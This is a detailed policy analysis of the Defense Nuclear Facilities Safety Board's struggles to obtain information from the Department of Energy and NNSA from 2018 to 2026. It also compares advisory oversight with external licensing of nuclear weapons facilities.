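The Pantex tester review stopped because the Board's staff could not get the documents anywhere else. The Department owns the plants, and its contractors write the safety analyses, record the accidents and plan the work. The NRC can revoke the license of a company that hides information, but the Board issues no licenses, so it depends on the Secretary's legal duty to cooperate and on officials' willingness to honor it.

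The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires the Secretary to "fully cooperate" with the Board and give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that the Board considers necessary for its work. The Secretary may deny information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

If the Secretary turns down a written request on either ground, he must notify the Board in writing. By January 1 and July 1 each year, the Board must send the congressional defense committees a list of these denials, and the Secretary must send them his own list with reasons. The law does not define "prompt" or set a penalty for refusing access. It also does not mention requests that the Secretary never answers, so the Board has to decide when silence amounts to a refusal.

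The Board also needs routine access, because its staff can only request documents they know exist. GAO reported that the Board had about ten resident inspectors in 2020, at five of the ten sites. Engineers covering the other sites depend more heavily on meetings, databases and reports that the Department's local offices circulate. If a work schedule stops arriving, they may not learn that a hazardous job is coming, and so may never ask for its safety analysis. Without routine access, they could still comment on the Department's general standards, but they could not tell the Secretary whether a particular building was safe.

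### A manual that both agencies helped to write

For more than 20 years the Department's staff followed a manual on how to deal with the Board. The two agencies worked together on the first version, issued in 1996. The last version dates from March 2001.

Under the manual, a manager asked for an unfinished document would first explain its status. If the Board's staff still thought they needed the document, the manager would hand it over with a note on its status. The manual also specified when officials should consult the Board's staff while writing an implementation plan.

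The Department had some good reasons to want a new manual. The old one gave the Board the power to accept or reject implementation plans, a power the statute does not give it. In 2006 the Secretary warned the Department's staff never to "confuse advice with authority and accountability." In 2015 a congressionally mandated commission found that the national laboratories sometimes mistook the Board's informal comments for formal recommendations and followed them, which contributed to excessive caution.

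These were complaints about officials who deferred too much to the Board. The Department could have dealt with them by reminding its staff that they were free to decline the Board's advice, without showing the Board less.

### Order 140.1 and the Board's objections

The Department tried to replace the manual several times between 2006 and 2011 without success. In 2017 the President told agencies to cut regulation, and the Department treated the manual as a regulation to review. That September the Deputy Secretary approved changes in how the Department dealt with the Board, to make the laboratories more efficient and reduce costs. A team of officials and laboratory staff began drafting a new order.

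The Board formally asked for the draft of Order 140.1 on December 18, 2017. NNSA's administrator sent a copy on April 26, 2018, and the Department issued the order only 18 days later. NNSA accepted some of the informal suggestions that the Board's chairman made in the meantime, but not those on worker safety and low-hazard buildings.

The order listed five grounds on which the Secretary could refuse access, although the statute had only two. The additional grounds covered:

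- drafts and other privileged records that the Department had not approved for release, along with meetings to discuss such drafts;
- records whose release would violate the Privacy Act, which protects personal information in government files;
- information without a reasonable relationship to the Board's functions.

The order also sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*.

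The Board, which then had four members, held three public hearings on the order between August 2018 and February 2019. At the first, Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette testified that the old manual had blurred the distinction between the Department, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers. At the second, Assistant Secretary Ann White argued that the order could not limit the Board because it gave instructions only to the Department's employees. The Secretary made much the same argument in a letter that December.

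White's argument was weak, because the Board gets its information from those employees. Bruce Hamilton, the Board's chairman, still accepted part of it. He told a House committee in April 2019 that he saw very little direct risk to the Board's access, since the Department's orders do not bind the Board. But he warned that the Board might have to use stronger tools such as subpoenas, which would slow its work.

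### The closed meetings at Pantex

The order's most serious effect on access was at Pantex. Before technicians work on a weapon, a group of experts examines the procedures, tools and training for weaknesses. The experts hear briefings, watch demonstrations, deliberate and write a report. The Board's staff had observed these studies since the 1990s and sat in on the deliberations as recently as February 2018. In May 2018 an NNSA official told them they could no longer attend the deliberations.

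The Board objected in June 2019. NNSA's administrator replied that the experts needed to speak freely, and that senior leaders of NNSA and the Department also stayed away from the deliberations. She offered the Board's staff a briefing afterward. The Board answered that it could not analyze the discussion independently if it heard only secondhand accounts.

NNSA's argument was serious, since it was applying the same restriction to its own leaders. But experts have more reason to fear a superior who controls their promotions than an outside engineer who listens and takes notes. The Board's staff had also attended for years, and GAO's detailed account of the dispute contains no example of their presence silencing anyone.

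In April 2020, after NNSA had turned away a resident inspector, the Board complained again. A week later the administrator agreed to let the Board's staff attend on a trial basis, only as observers. She kept the right to exclude them if the leader of a study group asked.

### What Congress changed in 2019

Nineteen months after the order, in December 2019, Congress amended the access section to rule out most of the Department's positions. The amendment required "prompt and unfettered" access, confirmed that the Secretary could refuse access on only two grounds, and created the twice-yearly reports on denials. It also barred the Board from publishing deliberative information.

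In March 2020 the Board told its staff that it understood "prompt" in the new text to mean without unreasonable delay, and "unfettered" to mean free of unreasonable bureaucratic steps. In its reading, the Secretary could deny access to an individual who lacked a clearance or had no need for the information, but could not use those grounds against the Board as a whole. Some of the Department's lawyers suggested to GAO that the Secretary could also refuse for reasons beyond the usual need-to-know test, but did not explain what those reasons might be.

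GAO pointed out that the amendments do not specifically mention the Department's meetings. The general duty of access probably covers them, since meetings are a source of information, but the Department can keep the Board out more easily than it could if the amendments mentioned meetings explicitly.

The Department issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020. Congress had directed it to work with the Board on the order, but Department officials drafted the changes themselves and then sent the Board a copy. The Board replied within two days that the draft would resolve its legal concerns.

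### Why some offices answered faster than others

GAO published its review that October. It found that several provisions of the 2018 order conflicted with the statute or had no basis in it. The Department disputed the finding, but GAO replied that the Department had not given it a legal analysis of the inconsistencies.

GAO also compared how two of the Department's offices at Savannah River had handled the Board's document requests between January 2017 and July 2020.

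| | Office of Environmental Management | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | About 3,700 | About 550 |
| Who approved a reply | The contractor could reply directly if the office knew about it | Five senior managers, including the site manager, reviewed the documents |
| Result | The office answered the vast majority | The median response time rose more than at the other office |

NNSA received about a seventh as many requests as Environmental Management but became slower to answer them. Part of the difference may be that its documents were more sensitive. At Los Alamos, however, the pattern was reversed. Environmental Management sent every document through a single central authority, and the Board's officials complained of slower replies, while NNSA generally let its contractor respond directly. The number of approvals therefore seems to have mattered more than which office held the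 documents.

The order delayed documents but did not stop the Board from getting them. The Department told GAO that it had given the Board more than 4,000 documents in the two years after the order took effect. Some requests took months, but an appeal to the Secretary usually worked. In January 2020 the Board raised five overdue requests at Los Alamos with him, and in May it raised ten at Savannah River. Soon after each appeal, the local offices supplied most of the Los Alamos documents and all of the Savannah River ones.

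The order also left contractors at three sites unsure whether they could talk to the Board's staff without a Department official in the room. It dropped the manual's instructions on implementation plans, so officials wrote the first plan for the 2019 Pantex recommendation without consulting the Board's staff and later had to rewrite it. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that earlier discussions would have saved work.

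### The 2022 agreement

GAO recommended that the two agencies put their working arrangements in writing. On February 17, 2022, the Deputy Secretary and the Board's chair signed a memorandum of understanding with 12 short promises. Career staff worked out the details in the Department of Energy's *Supplementary Agreement for Memorandum of Understanding* (2022).

| Subject | What the agencies agreed |
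|---|---|
| Documents | The Department normally supplies them within 15 business days, or 20 if they are classified |
| Resident inspectors | They get the same access as comparable site employees, including databases and mailing lists |
| Safety reviews | The Board's staff may observe with the same access as the review team |
| Draft directives | The Board can read and comment on drafts in the Department's online review system |
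| New regulations | The Department describes its plans at least 90 days before it publishes a proposal |
| Late reports | The Secretary tells the Board in writing that he needs more time |
| The Board's own reports | The Department checks drafts for protected information, and the Board decides what to publish |
| Disputes | Managers try to settle them within 20 business days, going to more senior officials if necessary |

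The agreement gave the Board much of what it had lost in 2018. Its list of reviews open to the Board's staff includes the nuclear explosive safety studies at Pantex, which had caused so much trouble. But the Department promised only to "strive" to meet the document deadlines and to give notice of regulations "as practicable." Either agency can end the supplementary agreement with 90 days' notice, and neither document the agencies signed lets the Board enforce it in court.

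For about three years the arrangement appears to have worked reasonably well. The Department denied the Board nothing in the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). It trained more of its staff and in May 2024 rewrote its guide to match the agreement. GAO marked all four of its own recommendations as implemented. The Department reported to Congress that it supplied more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in the year to September 2025. As late as July 1, 2025, Summers and Lee told Congress that they had no denials to report for the previous six months.

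### Refusals and silence from October 2025

The second dispute began in October 2025, the month the Board fell to one member, when NNSA's sites started leaving more of the Board staff's requests unanswered. One of the first was for the draft action plan of a team that the acting head of NNSA had set up in August to improve plutonium pit production. The team's tasks touched on reducing safety basis requirements, simplifying waste policy and reevaluating the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. The staff asked for the plan by October 24. By the following July they had received neither the plan nor a refusal.

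The staff also asked to see a study of pit production that the Deputy Secretary had ordered from the Department's internal assessment office. The office finished the study, but the Department did not hand it over. Outside advice is most useful on work like pit production, because the Department is under pressure to go faster and is considering changing the safety rules to do so.

On January 6, 2026, Lee reported that the Secretary had not formally denied the Board anything, though she was concerned about delays. Within weeks NNSA began to withdraw access the Board's staff had long taken for granted. It confirmed on January 28 that they could no longer listen to its regular safety call with the sites. The next day its Nevada office stopped sending them reports on operations and safety. In February the office cut off their access to its databases, and in March it shut them out of meetings on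 the site's safety bases. It did not tell them about any of these changes in Nevada.

### The March 2026 memorandum

The dispute and some of these restrictions predate the memorandum that James McConnell and Gregory Sosson sent to field managers on March 10. The memorandum gave the restrictions a general justification and spread them to other sites.

McConnell and Sosson told officials to withhold anything that might fall outside the Board's authority. They also told the field offices not to give the Board "executive deliberative information" or unfinished standards, orders or regulations. In their view, the Board may examine only standards that currently apply. They also told managers to protect the "Executive privileges of the President and the Secretary," the legal right of the executive branch to keep some of its internal discussions confidential.

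In the memorandum, McConnell and Sosson correctly reminded managers that the Board's staff cannot direct operations, and told them to keep cooperating with requests within the Board's authority. But they also wrote that the memorandum should take precedence over any conflicting order until the Department can revise that order. The Department had issued Order 140.1A in response to an act of Congress, and two officials below the Secretary set parts of it aside in a five-page memorandum. In a May 2026 report, the Department still told Congress that Order 140.1A governed its dealings with the Board. The report covered the year to September 2025, which may explain why it omitted the memorandum, but it left readers with outdated information.

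### The April letter and the July report

On April 29, Lee sent Secretary Chris Wright a list of 12 requests from the Board's staff that the Department had refused, cut back or ignored. Her letter was fairly conciliatory. She welcomed some recent "productive engagements" and hoped to resume regular talks with the Department's leaders. She asked Wright to explain within 30 days how he would meet each request or state that he had formally denied it.

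This was a sensible way to force a decision. The law gives the Secretary the power to refuse, but his subordinates had made the refusals so far. Wright could overrule them or take responsibility for their decisions, but he had done neither by the deadline. Some career officials had blamed earlier failures to respond on the Board's lack of a quorum, but the access section does not make the Secretary's duty depend on one.

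On July 10, DNFSB told Congress that its problems with access were "the most significant in its history." It listed eight explicit denials in the first half of the year.

| What the Board's staff wanted | NNSA's response | Reason NNSA gave |
|---|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety and operations call | Refused in January, but sent the slides | The call is only for NNSA and its contractors |
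| Nevada office reports on operations and safety | Stopped in January, later sent with passages removed | The passages concern other kinds of facilities |
| Nevada schedule of safety basis work | Stopped, later sent with passages removed | The same |
| Y-12 office's weekly report | Stopped in March, refused in April | It contains deliberative information |
| To observe meetings on infrastructure plans | Refused in May and June | The meetings come before decisions and largely concern other facilities |
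| Expert reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | Refused in June | The reviews are for internal use |
| To observe meetings on subcritical experiments in Nevada | Refused in June | An internal review decided against it |
| Schedule of those experiments | Refused in June | It goes beyond the Board's mission |

The Board also counted 17 constructive denials: three matters left over from January, five reports that the Department had failed to deliver since then, and nine staff requests. Events had already made two of the staff requests moot, but the Board included them for completeness. The total therefore slightly overstates how much information the Board was still waiting for, but not how often the Department had failed to answer.

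Three of the eight explicit denials concern meetings, which Congress had not mentioned in 2019. The Department was slow to answer in January, but by June its officials were refusing in writing. Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* understated this change by reporting the July list as a continuation of the trouble Lee had described in January.

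### Three refusals in detail

Before NNSA exempted two operations at Pantex from the safety basis rules, its own experts reviewed the exemption requests. The Board's staff asked for those reviews by May 8 so they could judge whether the exemptions had a sound technical basis and whether NNSA's approval process was adequate. On June 2 NNSA refused because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes."

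This is the least convincing of NNSA's reasons. Much of what the Board reads is internal, and the law makes no exception for internal documents. NNSA had already made its decision, so sharing the reviews could not disrupt it. An exemption removes the usual requirement for an approved safety basis, so the experts' reasoning matters more to an outside reviewer. Without that reasoning, the Board can see that NNSA waived the rules but not whether it had good reason to.

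NNSA holds meetings known as Master Asset Plan Deep Dives to decide which buildings and equipment to upgrade first, including equipment that protects people from nuclear accidents. The Board's staff had observed these meetings since NNSA began them a decade earlier. When the staff told the Nevada office in May that they planned to attend the next one, officials replied that it was "not appropriate for DNFSB attendance." In June NNSA extended the refusal to these meetings in general, saying that they take place before decisions are made and largely concern buildings outside the Board's authority.

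NNSA has a better case here. Managers competing for money may be less candid about a weak building if an outside critic is listening, and the Board has no role in overseeing office buildings. But "largely" implies that some of the discussion concerns defense nuclear facilities, and NNSA could have invited the Board's staff for that part. Timing matters because the Board can more easily argue for a new fire system before NNSA has committed the money to something else.

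The NNSA office at Y-12 used to send the Board's staff its "Weekly Highlights," which helped them follow events at the plant. NNSA stopped on March 26, saying that the reports contained deliberative information and that it had to comply with the March 10 memorandum. The staff asked again the next day, and NNSA refused on April 13.

A weekly report may well include an official's opinion on a pending decision. But it probably also contains facts about events at the plant, and the usual legal protection for deliberations covers advice and opinion much more than facts. NNSA could have removed the sensitive passages, as it did in Nevada. The Board still could not have checked what was missing, but this would have restricted it less than withholding the whole report.

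### Whether the Board should see drafts

The Department has good reason to keep its early discussions private. Officials need to be able to propose bad ideas, test them and drop them. If a rough draft can end up in a critical letter to the Secretary, they may write less down or settle difficult questions by telephone. The Department reacted this way in 2019, when it refused to discuss its rewrite of Part 830 with the Board because it expected the correspondence to become public.

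Early involvement may also make it harder for the Board's staff to criticize a rule they helped to shape. The Secretary made a version of this argument in 2006, when he warned that blurring the two agencies' roles would reduce the Board's independence.

A reviewer who sees only finished rules comments too late. By then officials have settled their disagreements, defended the result to their superiors and perhaps begun to change contracts. Insurance Journal reported that at the 2018 hearing Joyce Connery, then a Board member, argued that asking for an opinion after a decision "by definition leads to an uninformed decision." Critics of the order also pointed out that Congress wanted the Board involved early in the design of new buildings. Connery thought the Board should be involved early in safety orders and regulations too.

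Her argument is strongest for directives, which the Department can change without public notice. Reviewing a draft may be the Board's only chance to object before a directive takes effect. The Department used to circulate these drafts in an online system where its own safety experts also commented. By March 2026 it had stopped using that system, so the restriction may also have deprived the Department of some of their criticism.

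In late 2025, the Department was considering changes to Part 835, its regulation on protecting workers from radiation. One idea was to remove the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from all its directives and regulations. ALARA requires employers to reduce doses further below the legal limit wherever that is reasonable. The Board asked for the draft changes by December 18 and for the Secretary's memorandum on ALARA by January 6, but had received neither by July.

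The Board's other request, also due on December 18, was for a list of regulations that the Department might allow to expire. In late May 2026 the Department added expiry provisions to several regulations through a direct final rule, which an agency issues without waiting for comments on a proposal. The Board recorded that events had overtaken its request. The Board had asked more than five months before the rule appeared, well before the 90-day notice that the Department had promised for proposed regulations.

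### How the 2019 law deals with drafts

Congress addressed this conflict in 2019 with the ban on publishing deliberative information, which protects officials from publicity but still lets the Board advise them privately. The approach in the old manual was similar, since the staff could read a draft as long as they knew it was a draft.

The Board's right to see drafts comes from the Department's general duty to provide information, which has just two exceptions, neither concerning drafts. This clause only restricts publication, but it doesn't need to state the right again. Its ban on publishing deliberative information would also have little purpose if the Department could always withhold that information. GAO concluded in 2020 that the amendment confirmed the Board's access, and that even the earlier law had not restricted it. According to the Board, the Department accepted this in Order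 140.1A, in its guide for staff and in the 2022 memorandum.

Executive privilege is a harder objection, because the President's privilege comes partly from the Constitution and a statute may not be able to override it completely. But the Board is itself part of the executive branch, so a draft sent to it stays within that branch. McConnell and Sosson did not identify any document over which the President or the Secretary had claimed the privilege. They applied the privilege to whole categories of documents, including draft technical standards, which are unlikely to contain advice to the President.

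The Department's argument is therefore reasonable as policy but weak as law. Congress considered the risk that officials would be less frank, and addressed it by requiring the Board to keep drafts confidential rather than by letting the Department withhold them.

### The remedies and why they have not worked

The mildest remedy is the procedure in the 2022 agreement, under which managers try to settle a dispute within 20 business days. It suits disputes caused by a slow office or a misunderstanding. By July 2026 some of the Board's requests had been pending for more than eight months, and the refusals followed instructions from headquarters, which a local manager could not overrule.

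When the Board wrote to the Secretary about document delays in 2020, the local offices soon sent the documents. The Department's senior officials told GAO at the time that they had not known about the delays. In 2026 the Board made its request for an explanation a binding reporting requirement, but Secretary Wright did not reply.

The Board's stronger powers are hard to use when it has only one member, and it is unclear whether anyone can sign a subpoena or call a hearing. In 2018 the Board could summon the Deputy Secretary to explain the new order in public, and Congress had the record of those hearings when it amended the law. The Board also stopped posting most of its routine reports in July 2026, so it lost a way to tell the public what it could no longer see.

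That leaves Congress, which ended the first dispute. It could hold hearings, attach conditions to the Department's money or amend the law again. In 2018 the Department could argue that the statute was vague, but the current text requires "prompt and unfettered access," and the Department has restricted access anyway. Another amendment would therefore have to do more than strengthen the wording. A fixed deadline, or a rule that only the Secretary can sign a refusal, would be harder to avoid.

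The House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Nuclear Transparency Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June 2026, would require the Department to announce changes to safety directives for certain nuclear facilities within 24 hours. The bill may not cover the weapons sites. Even if it does, the Board would learn of a change only after the Department had made it.

The twice-yearly reports were meant to help Congress notice such problems, and in February 2020 they did. The Board reported its exclusion from the Pantex deliberations, and ten days later the Department sent the committees its reasons. Two months after that, NNSA let the observers back in. But the Secretary has to explain only the requests he has personally denied. If his staff refuse a request and he does not answer the Board's letters, he can argue that he has nothing to report.

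## Whether advice is enough, or a regulator is needed

The Department can reject the Board's advice, ignore its letters and close meetings to its staff without penalty. Congress took that risk in 1988, when it chose an adviser over a regulator so that no outsider could stop weapons production. Critics have attacked the choice from both sides. In the 1990s one Secretary of Energy tried to bring in an outside regulator, and in 2017 the Board's own chairman proposed abolishing the Board.

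The fullest defense of the advisory model is DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998), which the Board wrote when Congress was considering a regulator. The case for advice has four premises:

1. Whoever runs the plants must stay fully responsible for their safety.
2. Experts persuade better when they do not have to run a licensing process.
3. A Secretary who must answer in public pays a price for refusing good advice.
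4. Urgent defense work cannot wait for permits.

If all four hold, an adviser can achieve most of the safety that a regulator would, with less delay and at lower cost.

### Who is responsible for safety

The Secretary has to weigh safety against the country's need for weapons, while a regulator is responsible only for safety. The Board feared that under a regulator the Department would treat safety as a separate goal and lose sight of national security.

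But a power company remains responsible for its reactor after the NRC licenses it. The Board's own report first warned that a regulator would relieve the Department of much of its responsibility for the weapons program, but several pages later it conceded that the Department's responsibility for nuclear safety "would be undiminished," as it had been under environmental regulators. A regulator would instead take away the Secretary's freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable.

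There is a good argument for leaving that decision with the Secretary. Somebody has to compare a radiation risk with a gap in the arsenal, and voters can hold the President to account for the Secretary's choice. In practice, though, people far below the Secretary have sometimes made the decision, such as the site manager who approved the 2008 safety analysis at Los Alamos.

### Persuasion without a licensing process

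The Board argued that licensing hearings often turn into fights over legal procedure. It pointed to a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose application had failed after several years of hearings. The Board's engineers, by contrast, could help the Department while criticizing it. When the Department began turning its safety orders into regulations, the engineers reviewed the technical content during the work, and a senior official praised this as "seamless oversight." By late 1998 the Secretary had not rejected any of the 174 specific measures in the Board's first 38 recommendations.

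Persuasion depends on the Department of Energy's cooperation, and the Board has no license to revoke if the Department withholds documents. Licensing also requires the operator to show that a plant is safe, whereas the Board has to show that a plant is unsafe, often using information that the Department controls.

Supporters of the advisory model can reasonably reply that the Department cooperated for most of three decades, and that engineers who fear penalties or lawsuits may share less information. But since late 2025 the Department has withheld information that the law requires it to share, so its earlier cooperation was voluntary in practice.

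### The price of refusing in public

Congress expected that a Secretary would rather fix a problem than explain in public why he would not. Outright refusals are indeed rare, but the Department has stood by its refusal of the recommendation on the tritium facilities for more than six years. Accepting a recommendation and then delaying the work, as with Recommendation 2020-1, is even easier, because the Secretary never has to defend a refusal.

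Publicity worked once, when Congress rewrote the access rules after the Board held hearings on the Department's 2018 order. This required a Board with enough members to hold hearings and a Congress willing to legislate. The Secretary faces consequences for a public answer only if somebody with power over the Department acts on it.

### Weapons work that cannot wait

The Board's most important argument, in its own view, was that a regulator could deny a license and so stop work that the President and Congress had ordered, and that opponents of nuclear weapons could use licensing hearings to cause delay. As evidence, the Board cited a 1997 court case in which the government claimed that even a modest delay to the weapons program could have a serious impact. The government had an obvious reason to claim this, because it was defending the program against an environmental group's lawsuit.

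Safety problems also stop production when there is no regulator, as the shutdowns of the late 1980s showed. The Center for Public Integrity (2017), a nonprofit news organization, reported that Los Alamos later closed the country's only facility for making and fully testing plutonium cores while it tried to fix the facility's safety problems. If a regulator had forced repairs earlier, the shutdown might have been shorter.

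Because the Board only advises, the Department can choose when to stop a plant and can restart one in a crisis without asking anyone. That could matter a great deal in a war. But Congress could preserve this freedom under a regulator by letting the President suspend a license condition for a limited time. The need for speed is therefore a stronger argument for an emergency override than for having no regulator.

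### The advisory committee of 1995

In February 1994 four members of the House sponsored a bill to make the NRC license all of the Department's new nuclear weapons and research facilities. The bill never reached a vote, but in January 1995 Secretary Hazel O'Leary appointed a 25-member committee to study outside regulation. Its leaders were John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in private industry.

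That December, the committee concluded that widespread contamination and the immense cost of cleaning it up were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed," according to GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998). It wanted OSHA to protect workers, environmental agencies to keep their existing role, and either the NRC or a restructured Board to regulate facility safety. It would have left the safety of nuclear explosives, some of the most sensitive weapons work, with the Department.

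Joseph DiNunno, a Board member who served on the committee, refused to endorse its report. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno* (1995), he agreed that the Department had no reason in principle to keep regulating itself, except in parts of the weapons program. But he argued that most of the contamination dated from before 1980, when far fewer environmental laws applied to the Department, so it was poor evidence of what another regulator would add in 1995. He also objected that the committee expected the safety gains to justify the cost without having analyzed either. If Congress wanted a regulator, he preferred to enlarge the Board, because the NRC already had the commercial industry to oversee.

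In 1996 a group of federal officials, mostly from the Department, estimated the cost of two plans. Dividing the work permanently between the NRC and the Board would cost $50 million to $60 million a year. Moving all of it to the NRC over ten years would cost $150 million to $200 million a year. O'Leary chose the second plan, which would have abolished the Board and moved its remaining staff to the NRC. The NRC had not wanted the job in 1987, but in March 1997 it voted to accept it.

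### The NRC's trial at three sites

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, wanted to test outside regulation before asking Congress for a law. Between October 1997 and January 1999 the NRC practiced "simulated regulation" at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemistry center at Oak Ridge and a storage basin for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. Its staff compared each facility with the safety standards they thought appropriate, and for Berkeley they wrote a mock license. NRC (1999) reported that the three facilities would need few changes, if any, and that the agency could be their only outside regulator for radiation safety, given enough money and staff.

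The trial provides little evidence about weapons plants because it included none, and its sites had no reactors or heavy contamination. In NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), Carl Paperiello, a senior NRC official, acknowledged that the facilities were simpler than most and had all volunteered. Greta Dicus, an NRC commissioner, warned that many other facilities fell short of the safety level the NRC would prefer, and that regulating them would be very costly. The cost is an argument against regulation, but also an argument for it, because much of the expense would come from safety work that self-regulation had left undone.

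The NRC had found the three facilities safe, so its chairman asked what regulation would add. Paperiello answered that it would add a well-defined process, openness and public confidence. OSHA's inspectors found more problems, recording 75 violations of workplace rules at Oak Ridge. Of these, 54 were serious and two needed immediate correction.

The Department and the NRC disagreed about the cost. The Department estimated that the change would cost it $7 million to $23 million at the three sites, and perhaps $75 million more at Berkeley if the NRC forced it to dismantle two old accelerators early. Jones (1999) called the estimates inflated in GAO testimony to Congress, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*. Berkeley had always planned to dismantle the accelerators and now expected to pay about half of the $75 million. The NRC had said it would probably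 waive any early deadline, and Paperiello pointed out that the NRC had no legal authority over accelerators.

Bill Richardson, the third Secretary to deal with the question, ended the effort in February 1999. He told Congress that the trial had not shown many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits. The next year NRC (2000) testified that it could still do the job if Congress wanted it to. In *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* (2002), GAO reported that the Department's position had barely changed, but found that the science laboratories could qualify for licenses without prohibitively expensive upgrades.

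### What a regulator would cost

In its 1998 reply to Congress, the Board relied heavily on arguments about cost. The Department had estimated that complying with NRC regulation would cost it $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion, most of it in the first ten years. The Board had cost less than $15 million a year.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the billions covered all the Department's nuclear facilities, while the Board oversaw only the defense ones. GAO's findings at the trial sites are another reason to doubt the Department's estimates. But regulation would clearly cost more than advice. The NRC itself expected to need 1,100 to 1,600 more employees and $150 million to $200 million a year, at least ten times the Board's budget. At two uranium enrichment plants that the NRC already oversaw, regulation accounted for as much as 16 percent of yearly operating costs.

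Nobody estimated what accidents a regulator would prevent, so it is unclear whether that cost is too high. Even if inflation has doubled the NRC's figure, the new total would be about 2 percent of NNSA's 2026 spending on weapons, not counting the Department's own cost of complying.

The Board also objected to having one government agency regulate another. It wrote that under the NRC there would be "a regulator regulating the regulator regulating the contractors." In its view, a fine against the Department would only take money from repairs. The objection to fines is convincing, but it does not apply to a license condition that keeps a building closed until its sprinklers work.

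Edward McGaffigan, an NRC commissioner, also disliked the extra layer and proposed that the NRC regulate the contractor directly. If the contractor held the license, the NRC could treat a laboratory such as Berkeley like a large university that uses radioactive material. He thought the result would be "the worst of all worlds" if the Department held the license and kept all its own rules and inspectors. Regulation would be affordable only if the Department gave up much of its own oversight, which it showed no sign of doing during the trial.

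The NRC responded to many concerns about cost by saying it could grant waivers. In July 1999, for example, it gave the enrichment plants another year to finish earthquake upgrades. Waivers would lower the cost of regulation, but they would also reduce the safety benefit, since a regulator too can let old plants miss deadlines.

### The proposal to abolish the Board

On June 29, 2017, Sean Sullivan, a former submarine officer who had become chairman that January, wrote to the White House budget director to propose abolishing the Board. He called it a "relic" of the Cold War and argued that it now added value "only on the margins." In his view, the Department had since built a robust oversight system, including an Office of Enterprise Assessments that inspects sites and penalizes contractors. The Board had made the same argument against duplication in 1998 to keep a regulator out.

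Oak Ridge Today (2017) and the Center for Public Integrity, which had obtained the letter, described three versions of the plan.

| Proposal | Direct saving per year |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Board | About $31 million |
| Abolish the Board but move its technical staff to the Department | About $10 million |
| Keep a smaller Board and station most of its engineers at the sites | $7.2 million |

The middle proposal would have kept the engineers' knowledge but ended their independence, because they would have worked for the department whose plants they were judging.

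Sullivan also wrote that the Board caused "myriad unnecessary" costs for the Department, but he gave no examples, and nobody had measured them. The Board's advice can cost contractors tens of millions of dollars, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2018). That money is wasted only if the repairs were unnecessary.

The weapons laboratories had complained for years. A 2012 report from the National Academy of Sciences questioned why they had to "spend a great deal of time and overhead" on the Board's inspections. Charles Shank, who chaired the report's panel, was also a paid adviser to the company running a weapons laboratory in Albuquerque. He told a House subcommittee that year that the laboratories no longer needed the Board's special attention. At the same hearing, Eugene Aloise of GAO said the problems GAO kept finding came from ineffective oversight, not too much of it.

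Sullivan's correspondence undermined his argument about duplication. Three days before he proposed abolition, he signed a letter to NNSA about a uranium plant under construction at Y-12. The Board's staff had found that the design relied on fire pumps that could fail in an earthquake.

The Department's internal oversight also had a poor recent record. In October 2012 a senior NNSA official emailed a colleague about a coming "Train Wreck" at Los Alamos, where the laboratory was neglecting the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. Little happened until the following summer. In a later internal review, the NNSA blamed a culture of leaving problems to the contractor. The Center for Public Integrity found that over a decade the Department had forgiven about half of the fines it proposed for accidents at the weapons sites, and that contractors had collected more than 85 percent of their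 available bonuses.

Three of the Board's other four members told colleagues in writing that Sullivan did not speak for them. A coalition of local governments near Los Alamos opposed the plan, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Regional Coalition Of LANL Communities Opposes Elimination*. Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico added a clause to the Senate's defense bill to block the plan. Sullivan resigned in February 2018, and Congress kept the Board.

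His complaint about the Board's value had some support. That November, Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Has ‘Underperformed’; Relationship With DOE at ‘All-time Low,’ New Report Says* (2018) covered a review that found the Board was failing to fulfill its mission. But the Board's weakness would justify abolishing it only if DOE's internal checks were strong, and the evidence from Los Alamos suggests they were not.

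### An adviser with stronger remedies

Udall wanted to strengthen the Board, and Congress did so in 2019 by strengthening its right of access. The Board had not always wanted more power. In 1996 it told Congress that it needed no new means of forcing the Department to act, but Secretaries were then accepting its recommendations.

Congress could close the most obvious gaps without creating a regulator:

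- If the Secretary misses the deadline for answering a recommendation, the law could count that as a rejection, so that he would owe Congress his reasons.
- A change to a nuclear safety directive could take effect only after the Board has had the draft for a fixed period, such as 60 days.
- Members could stay until their successors arrive, whether or not the Board has a quorum.
- The Board could use its own lawyers to enforce its subpoenas and reporting requirements in court.

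The first three changes work even if the Secretary does nothing, so they avoid much of the risk that a Secretary who ignores his present duties might ignore new ones too. Going to court is less promising, since judges may be reluctant to settle a dispute between two agencies that answer to the same President. A 60-day wait would delay some changes that speed up weapons work, but only briefly, and the Board could not extend it.

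These rules would not help against a Secretary who openly refuses a recommendation and does not mind the criticism. The tritium facilities would be no safer under them unless Congress or the President stepped in.

### Project Velocity

The Department is now testing how well self-regulation works when production is urgent. An internal memorandum of October 17, 2025, described Project Velocity, a plan to rewrite dozens of safety, construction and oversight rules so that NNSA can modernize warheads faster. *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key* (Wilden, 2026) quoted a speaker named Williams as saying that NNSA was now "focused on weapons production."

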